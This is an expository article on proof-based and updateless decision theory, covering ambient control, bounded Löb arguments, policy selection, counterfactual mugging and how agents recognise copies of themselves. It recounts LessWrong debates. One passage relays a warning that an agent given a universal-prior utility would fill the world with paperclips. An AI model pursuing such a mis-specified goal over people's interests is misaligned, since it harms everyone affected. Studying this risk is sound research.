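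S proves A() = 1 by tracing the run. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* made the same point informally, saying that when a deterministic program without inputs returns a value, the run amounts to a proof that it does. So a claim about what a halting program returns is true exactly when S can prove it. This equivalence fails for the consistency of S, which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs.

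The agent can prove less than S can because the trace of its computation is far longer than N, with at least one stage for every string the search checks. A larger N doesn't help, since the number of strings grows exponentially with N. Nesov describes the agent as usually unable to infer whether a statement like A() = 1 is true, but able to make it true or false by deciding. An agent with an unlimited search would reach the trace, so the halting-oracle agent has a separate rule against predicting itself.

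*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains that if a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, S can prove that fact, for instance by checking every candidate. But that proof may itself need more than k symbols. A failed search for a proof of a sentence also doesn't prove the sentence's negation.

Sawin's argument also rules out a shorter proof of this agent's action. The program in Slepnev's puzzle has no such obstacle and finds a short proof of its own output.

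### Why the length of the sentence matters

When an agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, its description of itself has to fit within that length. The text of the agent above contains the number N, and `sentence(1, 1000000)` contains that text. If the programmer wrote N as a row of N strokes, the sentence alone would be longer than N symbols, so no proof of it could fit and the agent would return 0 in every world. A bound written as `10**100` takes only seven characters. Defining constants A and U shortens the sentence, but a proof that uses their definitions still has to include those definitions.

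The discussion of Slepnev's puzzle turned on a similar problem. In the version that he put on LessWrong's wiki as Cousin it, the program searches all proofs of up to nmax symbols for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and otherwise returns 0. Slepnev argued that it returns 1, by adding length limits to the proof of Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence "the program returns 1", and write □_n Q for "Q has a proof of at most n symbols". The argument uses bounds n1 to n6, all below nmax, and a sentence called box such that

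box ↔ (□_n1 box → P).

1. The program's code gives □_n6 P → P.
2. From a proof of box of at most n1 symbols, S can construct a proof of P of at most n6 symbols. So □_n1 box → □_n6 P.
3. Together these give □_n1 box → P, which is equivalent to box. So S proves box.
4. If that proof of box has at most n1 symbols, S can verify □_n1 box. With line 3, it proves P.

Line 4 needs n1 to be larger than the length of a proof about box, and box contains n1. Dai asked whether Slepnev could show that the bounds fit, since this step might force n1 above nmax however large nmax was. Slepnev had only "a very rough" argument that the length of the proof grows with the computational complexity of the numbers and not with their values. Complexity here means how many symbols it takes to describe a number, and a huge number can have a short description.

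Dai then got stuck on the existence of box, because the textbook diagonal lemma yields a formula with an existential quantifier and he did not see how to turn it into the string of code that the proof required. Slepnev suggested using quining, where box could be a snippet that holds its own source in a string s and returns `implies(proves(s, n1), eval(outputs(1)))`. He had assumed that quining and the diagonal lemma were the same thing, but guessed that this was wrong. Another commenter thought that the lemma would work except that it puts no bound on the size of box, and accepted the proof because quining keeps box small.

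The commenter was right that the diagonal lemma, as usually stated, does not mention length. But its proof constructs a sentence by filling a gap in a template, as a quine does, and the sentence's length depends mostly on the notation for numbers in S. O'Connor writes the number n as a sum of n ones. If a formula of 100 symbols has a code near 10^170, its numeral in this notation has about 10^170 symbols, compared with about 170 digits in decimal. With compact numerals, the diagonal lemma also gives a short sentence.

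A further objection was that the obvious way to prove box is to run it, which means searching all proofs of up to n1 symbols and takes far more than n1 steps. The reply was that n1 has to accommodate the size of the statement, not its execution time. Strictly, n1 has to exceed the length of a proof of box. The proof in lines 1 to 3 is short because it uses the definition of box without running the search.

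All this assumes a reasonable notation. One commenter imagined a formal language that needs 3^^^3 symbols (an unimaginably large number) to write "1", so that no proof of "the program returns 1" would fit within the bound. Slepnev guessed that even in an ordinary language the proof would have a length of about 10,000, so a search would have to try some 2^10,000 candidates. Another commenter estimated that a brute-force search could find proofs of length up to about 50 on a home computer and 500 on a computer the size of the universe.

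*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) replaces Slepnev's rough argument with an explicit function that bounds how much longer proofs become when S encodes and verifies them. For practical theorem provers this growth should be linear, according to the paper, because encodings of sequences and formulas can take space proportional to their length, and checking a typical step only requires comparing strings. The total increase in proof length from Löb's argument is still unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, as a function of k and the length of P, if S proves □P → P in k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large a proof bound such programs need.

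## Ambient control: how a decision settles the output of a fixed program

A control problem normally has a variable to adjust. For example, an engineer has a formula that gives a room's temperature for each heater setting, and looks for the best setting. The world program in Newcomb's problem, U(), has no such variable. It takes no input, and neither does A(), which it calls. If we replace each call with the code of A(), we get one long program that always returns the same number. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov explains how an agent can still control that number.

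### Statements that the agent can make true

The agent learns most of what it knows by proving it, but it usually cannot prove statements about its own action, such as A() = 1, before it decides. It can instead make A() = 1 true by returning 1, or false by returning 2. Since the agent has already proved A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, returning 1 also makes U() = 1,000,000 true.

This is all Nesov means by control. If the agent returns 1, then A() = 1 was true all along, but it was true because of how the code of A() selects an action. The decision doesn't change the code of U() or make a false statement true.

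He called this ambient control because the agent acts on the world "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere". If A() = 1 implies something about a part of the world program, the decision controls that part, even if the code of A() never runs there. The agent does not know in advance which parts it controls.

The code of U() determines its output, but U() cannot return anything until its calls to A() have returned, so the agent's deliberation is one of the steps that lead to that output. Nesov himself raises the objection that a decision comes too late if the output is already determined. He replies that the agent may be unable to work out what the output is, but can still work out what it is if the agent takes one box and what it is if the agent takes both, which is enough to choose.

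This shows why deciding is not pointless, but it covers only the action that the agent takes, which is returning 1. It does not explain why 1,000 was the right figure to compare with 1,000,000, since the implication that taking both boxes yields 1,000 has a false premise.

A reader on LessWrong also disliked the word "control". The reader argued that whether the number of a person's open eyes is odd or even depends on that person, but that the person doesn't control this parity in the usual sense, because it is an abstraction. If a light came on whenever the number was odd, the person would control the light. Nesov answered that a decision theory needs a notion of control to list the consequences the agent should evaluate, and that this notion has to cover mathematical facts if an agent can care about them. The reader still worried that the wording could sway people, because "controlling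 something as real as your laptop" sounds like a reason to act, while "some abstraction happens to be a function of you" does not. The wording makes no difference to the proof-search agent, which considers only what follows about U().

### The case against explicit dependence

Many people would write Newcomb's problem with a parameter that marks where the action enters:

```
def V(action):
    box1 = 1000
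    box2 = 0 if P() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

Here P() is the predictor, a program without parameters that provably returns the same value as A() but may have quite different code. The agent's output becomes the parameter of V. This is an explicit dependence: the problem statement itself marks the place where the action makes a difference. An agent that takes the marking at face value will treat P() as fixed and choose the best value of the parameter:

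| | P() returns 1 | P() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V(1) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| V(2) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

V(2) is 1,000 higher than V(1) in both columns, so this agent returns 2. P() also returns 2, so the agent gets 1,000. Nesov says the mistake is to privilege the marked place over the prediction, although the outcome depends on the decision through both.

His remedy is to plug the agent in, forget where the seams were, and recover all the dependences by proof:

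```
def U():
    return V(A())
```

The proof for one box now includes the predictor:

1. Assume A() = 1.
2. P() returns the same value as A(), so P() = 1 and box2 = 1,000,000.
3. The parameter of V is 1, so V adds nothing from box1.
4. Therefore A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.

If we assume A() = 2 instead, then P() = 2, box2 is 0, V adds 1,000 from box1, and U() = 1,000. The agent returns 1 and gets the million. Nesov concludes that the agent should reconstruct the dependence of the outcome on the action from the definitions of A() and U(), and that the problem statement should not include it.

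The world program doesn't have to call the agent. If we replaced A() in the last line with a third program that provably returns the same value, both moral arguments would still be provable.

A LessWrong post from March 2012, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, uses the same setting to describe causal decision theory, the standard theory that recommends taking both boxes. The post divides an agent's reasoning between a Simulator, which runs code for a limited number of steps, and a Correlator, which searches for proofs that two programs return the same value. A causal agent has only the Simulator. It treats the result of any computation it can't finish as an unknown, assumes some probability distribution over the unknowns other than its own action, and maximizes expected utility. If p is its probability that P() returns 1, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking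 both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both whatever p is.

A commenter asked what this agent does when the world program calls the same function twice, as in the original program for Newcomb's problem. The reply was that even a causal agent then sees that it influences both calls, and takes one box. In this model, the two theories disagree only when the predictor is a separate function. The model does not represent the view of two-boxers who believe that a decision affects only the second call.

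One critic on LessWrong preferred to keep the parameter. In this version, the decision theory takes the world program's source and outputs a strategy, which the world program then takes as input. This keeps the question separate from the answer and excludes silly problems, such as a world that pays a dollar if the agent's source code is a prime number. Defenders of the parameterless form pointed out that a human mind runs inside the universe it is trying to influence. The prime-number world is also harmless, since every action has the same outcome there.

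The critic knew of no important problem that couldn't be put in explicit form. Nesov did not deny that each problem has a correct form, but said that knowing one exists doesn't help anyone find it. V supports his point, because it looks like a natural statement of Newcomb's problem but leads to the worse choice.

### From programs to axioms

The agent proves things about U() and never runs it, so the utility doesn't have to come from a program. In his follow-up post of October 2010, Nesov allows any set of axioms to define the constant U, the actual utility. Consider this program:

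```
def B():
    if A() == 1:
        while True:
            pass
```

B() runs forever if A() returns 1 and stops if A() returns 2. Let U be 1 if B() never stops, and 0 if it stops. This defines U without giving a procedure for computing it. Someone who ran B() to find out whether U is 1 would never get the answer. The agent instead proves that if A() = 1, B() never leaves its loop, so U = 1, and that if A() = 2, B() stops, so U = 0. It therefore returns 1.

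The outcome could also be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure, provided the agent can rank the outcomes it proves. The definition of A can be a direct translation of the agent's code into arithmetic or something much less direct, as long as it specifies the value the code returns.

Ambient control can also work in a world that is not deterministic. It relies only on what Nesov calls logical determinism, meaning that a definition fixes the thing it defines. Axioms could describe a universe in which some events happen by chance and define U as an average over their possible outcomes. The agent could then control that average.

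Nesov concludes that in principle nothing is exempt from ambient control, since one can write axioms for anything. This still allows for things that the agent's action doesn't change. If the axioms define U as 7 × 8, the agent proves U = 56 whichever action it assumes. Nesov would call this definition constant with respect to the agent. Most of mathematics is presumably constant in this way for any given agent.

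### Preference as a definition

Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. This definition specifies both how outcomes are ranked and which outcomes the actions lead to. Ordinarily, a preference is only the ranking, and a separate model describes what the actions lead to. A reader of the first post found the function names misleading, because agent() seemed to contain only the choosing, while the agent's goals and knowledge were all in world(). The reader suggested renaming agent() to choice() and world() to expected-value-of-decision-by-agent(). Nesov replied that world() was part of the agent and would become its preference in the next post.

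The agent's preference is the definition of U, not the value of U. If the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, then U = 1,000,000, and the one-line program `return 1000000` defines the same number. But an agent with that program as its preference would prove the same outcome for both actions and have no reason to choose one box over two.

Another reader objected to this, because many different programs compute the same function, and an agent with limited resources may be able to prove more about one than about another. The reader suggested identifying the preference with the function instead. Nesov answered that a program without parameters computes a single number, and the number alone gives the agent nothing to reason from. This answer rules out the proposal, but the original concern remains, because two world programs can respond to the agent's action in exactly the same way and one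 of them may still require proofs that exceed the agent's bound.

Possible worlds are defined as the outcomes that appear in moral arguments the agent has proved. If the agent can rank any two integers, every integer is a possible outcome, but in Newcomb's problem the only possible worlds are 1,000 and 1,000,000. Nobody has to list the alternatives or state how good each would be. The agent values only the actual environment, as Nesov puts it, and the apparent value of counterfactual worlds is an artifact of the moral arguments.

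In the follow-up post, the agent's reasoning starts from the system S, a definition of A and a separate definition of U, and produces a set of moral arguments that can replace the definition of U. In Newcomb's problem, the definition of A implies A = 1. Together with the moral argument A = 1 → U = 1,000,000, this gives U = 1,000,000 without further use of the world program. The replacement works only if one of the moral arguments is about the actual action, which is certain when the agent has to act on one of them. When a reader asked why anyone would want to make this replacement, Nesov answered that it shows the purpose of the search, which is to express in terms of the action a utility that was defined without mentioning it.

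### Why the utility function is unique

One way to express utility in terms of the action is a function. Nesov defines a utility function as a function F that meets two conditions:

- the agent proves F(A) = U;
- for each possible action X, the agent proves F(X) = Z for some possible utility Z.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes functions that the agent can't use. For example, a function that returns U for every input would satisfy the first condition, but the agent couldn't use it to compare actions because the agent doesn't know the value of U.

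Once the agent has proved that U = F(A) for a utility function F, it can prove the moral argument A = X → U = Z for every possible action X, where Z = F(X). This helps when there are many actions. Suppose that A() may return any whole number up to a billion and that U() returns 100 − (A() − 7)². One short proof that U = 100 − (A − 7)² replaces a billion separate moral arguments, and the agent only has to find the action that maximizes this function, which is 7.

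Any two utility functions that meet the conditions agree on every possible action. Suppose instead that two such functions, F and G, give F(X) = Z and G(X) = Z′ for some possible action X, with Z ≠ Z′. Then the agent proves A = X → U = Z from F and A = X → U = Z′ from G. Under the same assumptions, the earlier argument that each action appears to have one outcome rules this out.

Uniqueness holds only for what the agent can prove, and S proves more than that. If the agent returns 1, S proves A = 1 by tracing the run. Take a function G with G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 50,000,000. S proves G(A) = U because it proves A = 1 and can evaluate G at both actions. If the agent could prove G(A) = U, it could also prove F(A) = G(A). Since F and G differ at 2, it would then have proved that it does not take both boxes.

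The same reasoning explains why V, the version of Newcomb's problem with a parameter, is not a utility function in Nesov's sense, even though it takes an action as input and gives the right utility for the actual one. V meets the first condition, because U() is V(A()) by definition, but it fails the second. For an agent that takes one box, V(2) is 1,001,000. To prove this, the agent would have to prove that P() does not return 2, and since P() = A(), it would then have proved that it does not take both boxes.

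### Chaitin's constant and the arithmetical hierarchy

In December 2011, Slepnev extended the idea to an uncomputable object, the universal prior, in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*. The prior gives each finite string of bits a probability, roughly the chance that a universal computer running a random program will output that string. The definition covers all programs, including those that contain the agent, so the agent's action can affect the probabilities. Slepnev saw this as a way to make an agent care about the real world without first knowing its physics. One could choose a string that describes the shape of a paperclip and ask the agent to make that string more probable. The agent would find our universe among the programs, notice itself running there, and fill the world with paperclips. He called the idea scary because well-meaning people might try it with a description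 of human happiness.

Within a week, another LessWrong user had applied the same thought to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and no program is the beginning of another. The first n bits of Ω contain enough information to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. Run all programs side by side, and add the term for each one that stops, until the total reaches the number given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never stop, because its term would push the total above Ω.

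If the program B() from above is k bits long, it contributes 2^(−k) to Ω when A() returns 2 and nothing when A() returns 1. Returning 2 does not necessarily make Ω larger, since another program of similar length may halt only when A() returns 1. Still, Ω is a fixed mathematical constant whose definition depends in infinitely many places on what the agent does.

The user then extended the argument to the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies statements about numbers by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "This program stops" is near the bottom, because it says only that there is a step at which the program stops. "This program stops on every input" is one level higher, because it says that there is such a step for every input. An oracle for Ω can answer questions of the first kind, but programs that use this oracle have their own halting problem, which needs a stronger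 oracle, and so on without end. Since the agent influences Ω and each oracle's answers depend on the one below, the agent seemed to control the entire hierarchy, which the user found hard to believe.

Paul Christiano saw no problem with this conclusion, and that resolved most of the confusion. A simple construction shows why the conclusion is harmless. For any true sentence Q, at any level of the hierarchy, the agent makes the sentence "A() = 1 and Q" true by returning 1 and false by returning 2. So every level contains sentences that depend on the agent, but this gives the agent no influence over Q.

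Nesov, who was himself confused by the setting, added the restriction that an agent controls something only to the extent that how that thing depends on the agent's action guides the action. The agent therefore has to be able to predict what its possible actions imply. Under this restriction, an agent that relies on proofs can control whether B() stops but hardly any of the bits of Ω. Gregory Chaitin proved that a sound formal system can determine only finitely many bits of Ω. Suppose the agent returns 1 after proving in S that A = 1 implies that the nth bit of Ω is 1. S also proves A = 1, so it determines the nth bit. For all but finitely many n, then, no such moral argument exists for the action the agent takes, however long it searches. Slepnev accordingly addressed his warning about paperclips to anyone who might invent "a powerful math intuition device", not to users of proof search.

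Dai had already included both restrictions in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His last example considers the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent in such a multiverse would need preferences over all of mathematics and would try to optimize all of it, but could do so only for the parts that logically depend on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

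### Ambient decision theory and Dai's theory

Nesov named the study of this kind of control "ambient decision theory". *Ambient Decision Theory*, a wiki entry Nesov wrote with others, describes it as a variant of updateless decision theory that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. It emphasizes how an agent controls which structure a fixed definition defines. The entry treats this control as separate from updatelessness, which concerns what an agent does with its observations.

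Nesov had earlier seen a greater difference between the two theories. In May 2010, commenting on AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, he wrote that Dai's agent does not look for copies of itself and only accepts a problem statement that lists its locations. On this reading, Dai's theory would have the explicit dependence that Nesov criticized four months later. AlephNeil asked whether such an agent would take both boxes if the predictor simulated a program with the agent's source code under another name. He suggested that mathematical intuition surely extends to noticing that two programs have the same code.

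Dai then explained that S in his examples stands for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows through quining, and that he had never intended the agent to be told where it is located. The agent is supposed to deal implicitly with copies, predictions and anything else logically related to it. Dai's original post includes looser relations than equality, such as a program that always returns the first bit of the agent's output. He admitted that his way of handling this had problems he did not know how to solve. Nesov withdrew his reading. The intuition subroutine already included the search for the points where the agent affects the world, and Nesov concluded that Dai's theory was "secretly ambient control, expressed a notch less formally".

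Nesov credits Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision can control the environment through more points than the agent's actual location. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the problem statement includes a causal graph that shows those points, whereas Dai's and Nesov's agents have to infer them.

In a later exchange, Nesov suggested combining moral arguments with the probabilities in Dai's theory by having the intuition subroutine estimate the probability that a moral argument is true. This is difficult because a material implication is at least as probable as the falsity of its premise. An agent that is 99 percent sure it will not take both boxes must therefore assign a probability of at least 99 percent to A = 2 → U = 50,000,000.

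## Choosing a policy instead of an action

The agent program A() takes no input, but its actions can still depend on observations if it returns a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* asked why the world program should not pass A() a parameter, for example to tell the agent which player it is in a game with unequal payoffs. Nesov preferred to leave A() as it was and have it return a policy instead of an action, so that the agent unconditionally makes "a single conditional choice".

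An agent that may see a red or a green light, and may stop or go, has four policies. The search now looks for theorems of the form A() = f → U() = u, where f is a policy. To respond to an observation x, a second program looks up the entry for x:

```
def respond(x):
    return A()[x]
```

A() runs the same search and returns the same policy whatever x is. The agent is updateless because it uses the observation only to look up an entry in the finished table, not in the proofs. As Nesov puts it, plans can be conditional on observations, but observations are not criteria for choosing between plans.

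### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails. As a world program:

```
def U():
    f = A()
    heads = 10000 if f['tails'] == 'pay' else 0
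    tails = -100 if f['tails'] == 'pay' else 0
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

The program tosses no coin. It works out both sides and averages them, so it is as deterministic as the program for Newcomb's problem. The proof for paying is short:

1. Assume A() = f, where f pays on tails.
2. Then heads = 10,000 and tails = −100.
3. Therefore U() = 9,900 / 2 = 4,950.

A policy that refuses to pay yields 0 on both heads and tails, so U() is 0 as well. The agent adopts a policy that pays, and hands over the 100 when it sees tails.

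Slepnev discusses this problem in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). One reader did not see how a decision made after tails could affect the world where the coin landed heads, since the agent there knows something different. Another commenter explained that when the predictor models how the agent would respond to tails, that model is an instance of the agent with tails as its input, even if the coin landed heads. This is why the program's line for heads reads `f['tails']`.

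The agent pays only if heads is likely enough. If the probability of heads is p, the expected value of paying is 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/101.

### What goes wrong when observations become premises

Suppose the agent sees tails, adds "the coin landed tails" to its axioms, and counts only the utility it gets when the coin lands tails. It proves that paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0, so it refuses. Both theorems are correct, but the predictor can foresee this refusal and pays nothing on heads, so such an agent averages 0 instead of 4,950.

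A worse failure is possible when the observation depends on the agent's own response. In the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and gives it a ride only if he predicts that it will pay him 10,000 once they reach the city. Let the rescue be worth 1,000,000. An agent that adds its observations to S would reason as follows in the city:

1. The driver gave me a ride (the added premise).
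2. He does so only if I pay. So I pay.
3. Therefore "I refuse → U() = 50,000,000" holds, because its premise is false.

The agent refuses, the driver predicts this, and the agent stays in the desert. The added premise was false, since the ride took place only in the driver's prediction. The agent is guaranteed to receive the utility it has proved only if its axioms are true, so the guarantee no longer applies. Without the premise, the agent proves that the policy of paying yields 990,000 and that of refusing yields 0, and it pays. When a reader of Nesov's post asked whether the agent fails on this problem, one answer was that it doesn't, because evidence cannot get into its proofs and produce "bad moral arguments".

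A commenter named Vaniver thought that a decision theory that ignores evidence must be terrible. A blackjack player, for instance, has no reason to think about the cards that other versions of the player hold. Slepnev replied that the theory agrees with ordinary decision theory here. If w(x) is the probability of hand x, the world program returns

U = Σ w(x) · payoff(x, f(x)).

Each entry of the policy appears in only one term, so the best policy is the best play for each hand. A player who updates would choose the same plays.

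Vaniver also objected that nobody should buy a lottery ticket known to be a loser in the hope that the seller would have made the same offer with a winning one. A policy-choosing agent would not buy it either. Its policy has separate entries for winning and losing tickets, and its payoff from a winning ticket depends on the entry for winning tickets, so it can buy winners and refuse losers. Counterfactual mugging is different because the response to tails affects the payoff on both sides of the coin.

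### Dai's correction of 2010

An updateless agent can still choose its actions one at a time, as in Dai's original theory. That is enough for counterfactual mugging, where only the response to tails matters. Dai had assumed that outputs chosen separately would always form the best mapping from inputs to outputs. In February 2010 he published a counterexample and a correction in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

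In the counterexample, two copies of the agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each chooses between two outputs, here called left and right. Each copy gets 10 if their outputs differ, for a total of 20, and nothing if they match.

A proof-search agent A(x) can take the observation as input and choose one action. On input 1, it searches for a theorem of the form A(1) = left → U() = u. But U() is 20 if A(2) is right and 0 if A(2) is left, and the world program doesn't determine which A(2) is. The utility of A(1) = right also depends on A(2), so there is no intended proof for either action. The copy that receives input 2 has the same problem. If both copies use the same default action, U() is 0.

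An agent that chooses a policy has four moral arguments:

| Response to 1 | Response to 2 | U() |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0 |
| left | right | 20 |
| right | left | 20 |
| right | right | 0 |

Two policies tie for the best outcome, but both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, for example by keeping the first policy they find. If they keep the policy in the second row, the copy with input 1 goes left, the copy with input 2 goes right, and together they get 20.

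Choosing a policy also helps when there are no ties to break. Suppose an experimenter tells one copy to press button 1 and the other to press button 2. The copies get 500 if both obey, 100 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does, and there is a single best policy. But A(1) = 1 implies only that U() is either 500 or 100, which is not a moral argument of the required form. The policy "press the button you are told to press" provably yields 500.

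The agent could act on weaker theorems. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev described a choice between 5 and 10 in which either action brings 1 more if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. Nesov suggested that the agent compare the sets of possible outcomes, {5, 6} and {10, 11}. The same idea would handle the buttons, because the worst result of obeying is as good as the best result of disobeying. It does not help in Dai's game, where left and right both have the set {0, 20}.

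Dai's intuition subroutine could in principle solve that game. If the copy with input 1 is certain that left leads to 20 and right to 0, and the other copy is certain of the reverse, they choose different outputs and both are correct. But the opposite pair of beliefs would work equally well, and if both copies are certain that left leads to 20, both go left and get 0. Someone who already knows the solution can pick suitable beliefs, but this doesn't provide a general method for finding them.

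Dai called the corrected theory UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. The intuition subroutine, which McAllister writes as M, now judges a whole mapping f instead of one output for one input: M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs have the execution histories E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the f* that maximizes

Σ_E M(f, E) · utility(E),

and on input X it returns f*(X). The input plays no part in the sum, so the agent can do the calculation once, before it observes anything, and remember the result. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) accordingly allows the "action" in a moral argument to be a strategy, and refers readers to Dai's post for why that might be better.

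*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes the difference as one between local and global optima. The versions of the agent in different situations are like players in a game who all have the same utility function. Even such players can end up at a local optimum that isn't the global one. Suppose two copies with different inputs get 10 when both go left, 20 when both go right and nothing otherwise. If both go left, neither can gain by switching on its own.

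### The number of policies

With k actions and m possible observations, there are k^m policies. Two actions and ten observations give 1,024 policies, and two actions and twenty observations give more than a million. Choosing an action separately for each of the twenty observations would take only 40 evaluations.

The number of policies grows much larger when observations arrive in sequence, because the agent needs a response to every possible history. If it sees one of two things at each of ten steps, and chooses between two actions before each observation, there are 1,023 histories and 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* puts the running time of the obvious method at double-exponential in the number of steps. It also explains that no shortcut works in every world, because for any policy there is a world that gives a good outcome to that policy alone and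 a terrible one to all others.

A proof-search agent also has a problem with the length of the sentences it must prove. The sentence A() = f → U() = u has to include a description of f, and a table with 1,023 entries takes more than 1,023 symbols. Policies that follow a simple rule have shorter descriptions, so a bounded search may consider only those. In worlds with more structure, such as the blackjack game, the agent can avoid most of the work by proving that U is a sum in which each response affects one term.

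### Weights on worlds

The probability of the coin toss enters the agent's reasoning only through the division by 2 in the last line of U(). More generally, one can write a program for each possible world and define

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …,

with weights that stay fixed whatever the agent observes. A reader asked Slepnev whether these weights were just probabilities under another name. He replied by asking what they would be probabilities of. A sorting program called on the list (1, 3, 2) runs in every world that makes this call, and there is no fact about which of these worlds it is "in".

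Slepnev thought that the theory could use any prior, meaning any initial assignment of weights, and that toy problems use small, specialized ones. Nesov answered that toy problems have no prior, "just one utility definition of interest". He is right about the proof-search agent, which compares 4,950 with 0 whether the ½ in the definition measures how likely each side of the coin is or how much the agent cares about it. The definition need not be a weighted average. If U is the product of the amounts of chocolate in two worlds, the agent will want some in both, and no fixed weights on the two amounts express this preference.

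Whoever writes U must therefore specify in advance how each world responds to every policy, including much that an ordinary agent would learn by observation. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* objects that updateless agents take in all this data at the start "with no explanation of where it comes from".

Slepnev's 2011 proposal, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, which defines utility by the universal prior's probabilities for chosen strings, was an attempt to write such a definition for the real world. It avoids having to detect people, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program. The utility need not simply increase with the probability of one string. Slepnev also suggested keeping a balance between paperclips and staples by minimizing

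|P(a) − P(b)|,

where P is the universal prior, a is a string that describes a paperclip and b one that describes a staple. This is not an average of utilities over worlds, since what happens in one world affects whether more paperclips in another are desirable.

Commenters doubted that control over the string would extend to the thing it describes. One pointed out that a description of the particles in a piece of computer memory looks nothing like the string stored there. Another replied that a relatively short program could convert one into the other. A skeptic suggested testing this in the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which people have built working computers, by letting one run for a while and then trying to extract its memory contents from the raw data. The conversion program's length matters because the universal prior gives less weight to longer programs. If finding and reading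 the memory takes a very long program, changing what is stored there hardly changes the string's probability.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers a related family of definitions, which take expected values under a prior and describe the world in terms of a model that people are born with or acquire in early childhood. An updateless agent with such a utility function would care about anything that a simple enough program can decode into a concept in that model.

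## Recognizing copies of oneself written in different code

In Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor P(), called agent2() in his post, returns the same value as A() but may have quite different code. The second box is empty if P() returns 2, and the player gets the extra 1,000 if A() returns 2. The intended proofs for this world depend on the lemma P() = A(). If the agent can prove this lemma, it can replace P() with A() in the world program, which recovers the original problem and its two moral arguments.

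How hard the lemma is to prove depends on how P() works. Suppose it runs the agent's search with different variable names, looking for the same theorems about A() and U(). Once both programs have written out the sentences they are searching for, S can prove by induction that after any number of further steps they are at the same line, with equal values in corresponding variables. So they return the same value. The proof doesn't show which value this is, and its length depends on the length of the code, not of the run. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a post about how agents locate themselves in the world, describes this as a shortcut, because the agent cannot predict its own action but can infer that a copy computes the same function.

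Other changes can keep the agent from proving that P() = A(). Suppose P() checks the strings in reverse order. S can prove that the highest utility in a finite list doesn't depend on the order. But when two theorems are equally good, the agent keeps the first one, and a search in reverse order keeps the other. To prove P() = A(), the agent would have to show that no two actions tie for the best utility, which it doesn't know until its search is over. The problem disappears if P() also breaks ties the way the agent does.

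A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asked whether the knowledge that two players are identical belongs in the world program or in the agent. Slepnev answered that it must be "derivable by inspecting the program as a whole", and called this a very strong condition, but one that can hold. The copy doesn't have to be a separate function. If someone scrambles the code of U() beyond recognition, but S can still prove that the result equals U(), the agent can use that proof to unscramble the code.

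### Replacing the calls with constants

Benja Fallenstein asked Slepnev about a simpler method, which replaces each visible call to the agent with a constant and runs the world. This method cannot use the lemma P() = A(). In Nesov's variant, it replaces A() but leaves P() alone. If P() is a rewritten copy of an agent that uses the same method, running the world calls P(), which runs the world again, and the recursion never ends. If P() works in some other way and does stop, the second box holds the same amount in both runs. Taking both boxes then comes out 1,000 ahead because the method mistakenly relies on an explicit dependence.

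A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested combining substitution with proofs. The agent would replace calls to itself with an arbitrary program X and look for an action p such that S proves that no X does better than the program "return p". Another commenter objected that this fails in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the agent with a different name, A'(). By substituting constants for A(), the agent learns only how A'() fares against a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. A'() defects against both, so the agent defects too.

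The first commenter then added a preliminary stage. For each program A_i() that the world calls, the agent tries to prove A_i() = A(), and it replaces the calls for which it succeeds. After the substitution, the agent compares programs that actually return the constants, so it needs no implications with false premises. The reply was that this would work if every step was valid, but that the step "for all i" looked shaky. The agent needs a list of candidates, and a scrambled world program doesn't supply one. Slepnev said in the same discussion that nobody knew how to "factor" one program by another, that is, to find everything in U() that correlates with A(). The search for moral arguments doesn't require such a list, because any proof that A() = a implies U() = u will do.

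### When the agent cannot prove the lemma

No program can decide, for every program P(), whether P() returns the same value as A(). Suppose P() runs some program T() and, if T() stops, returns A(). P() then returns the same value as A() exactly when T() stops, so a program that could decide this for every P() could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

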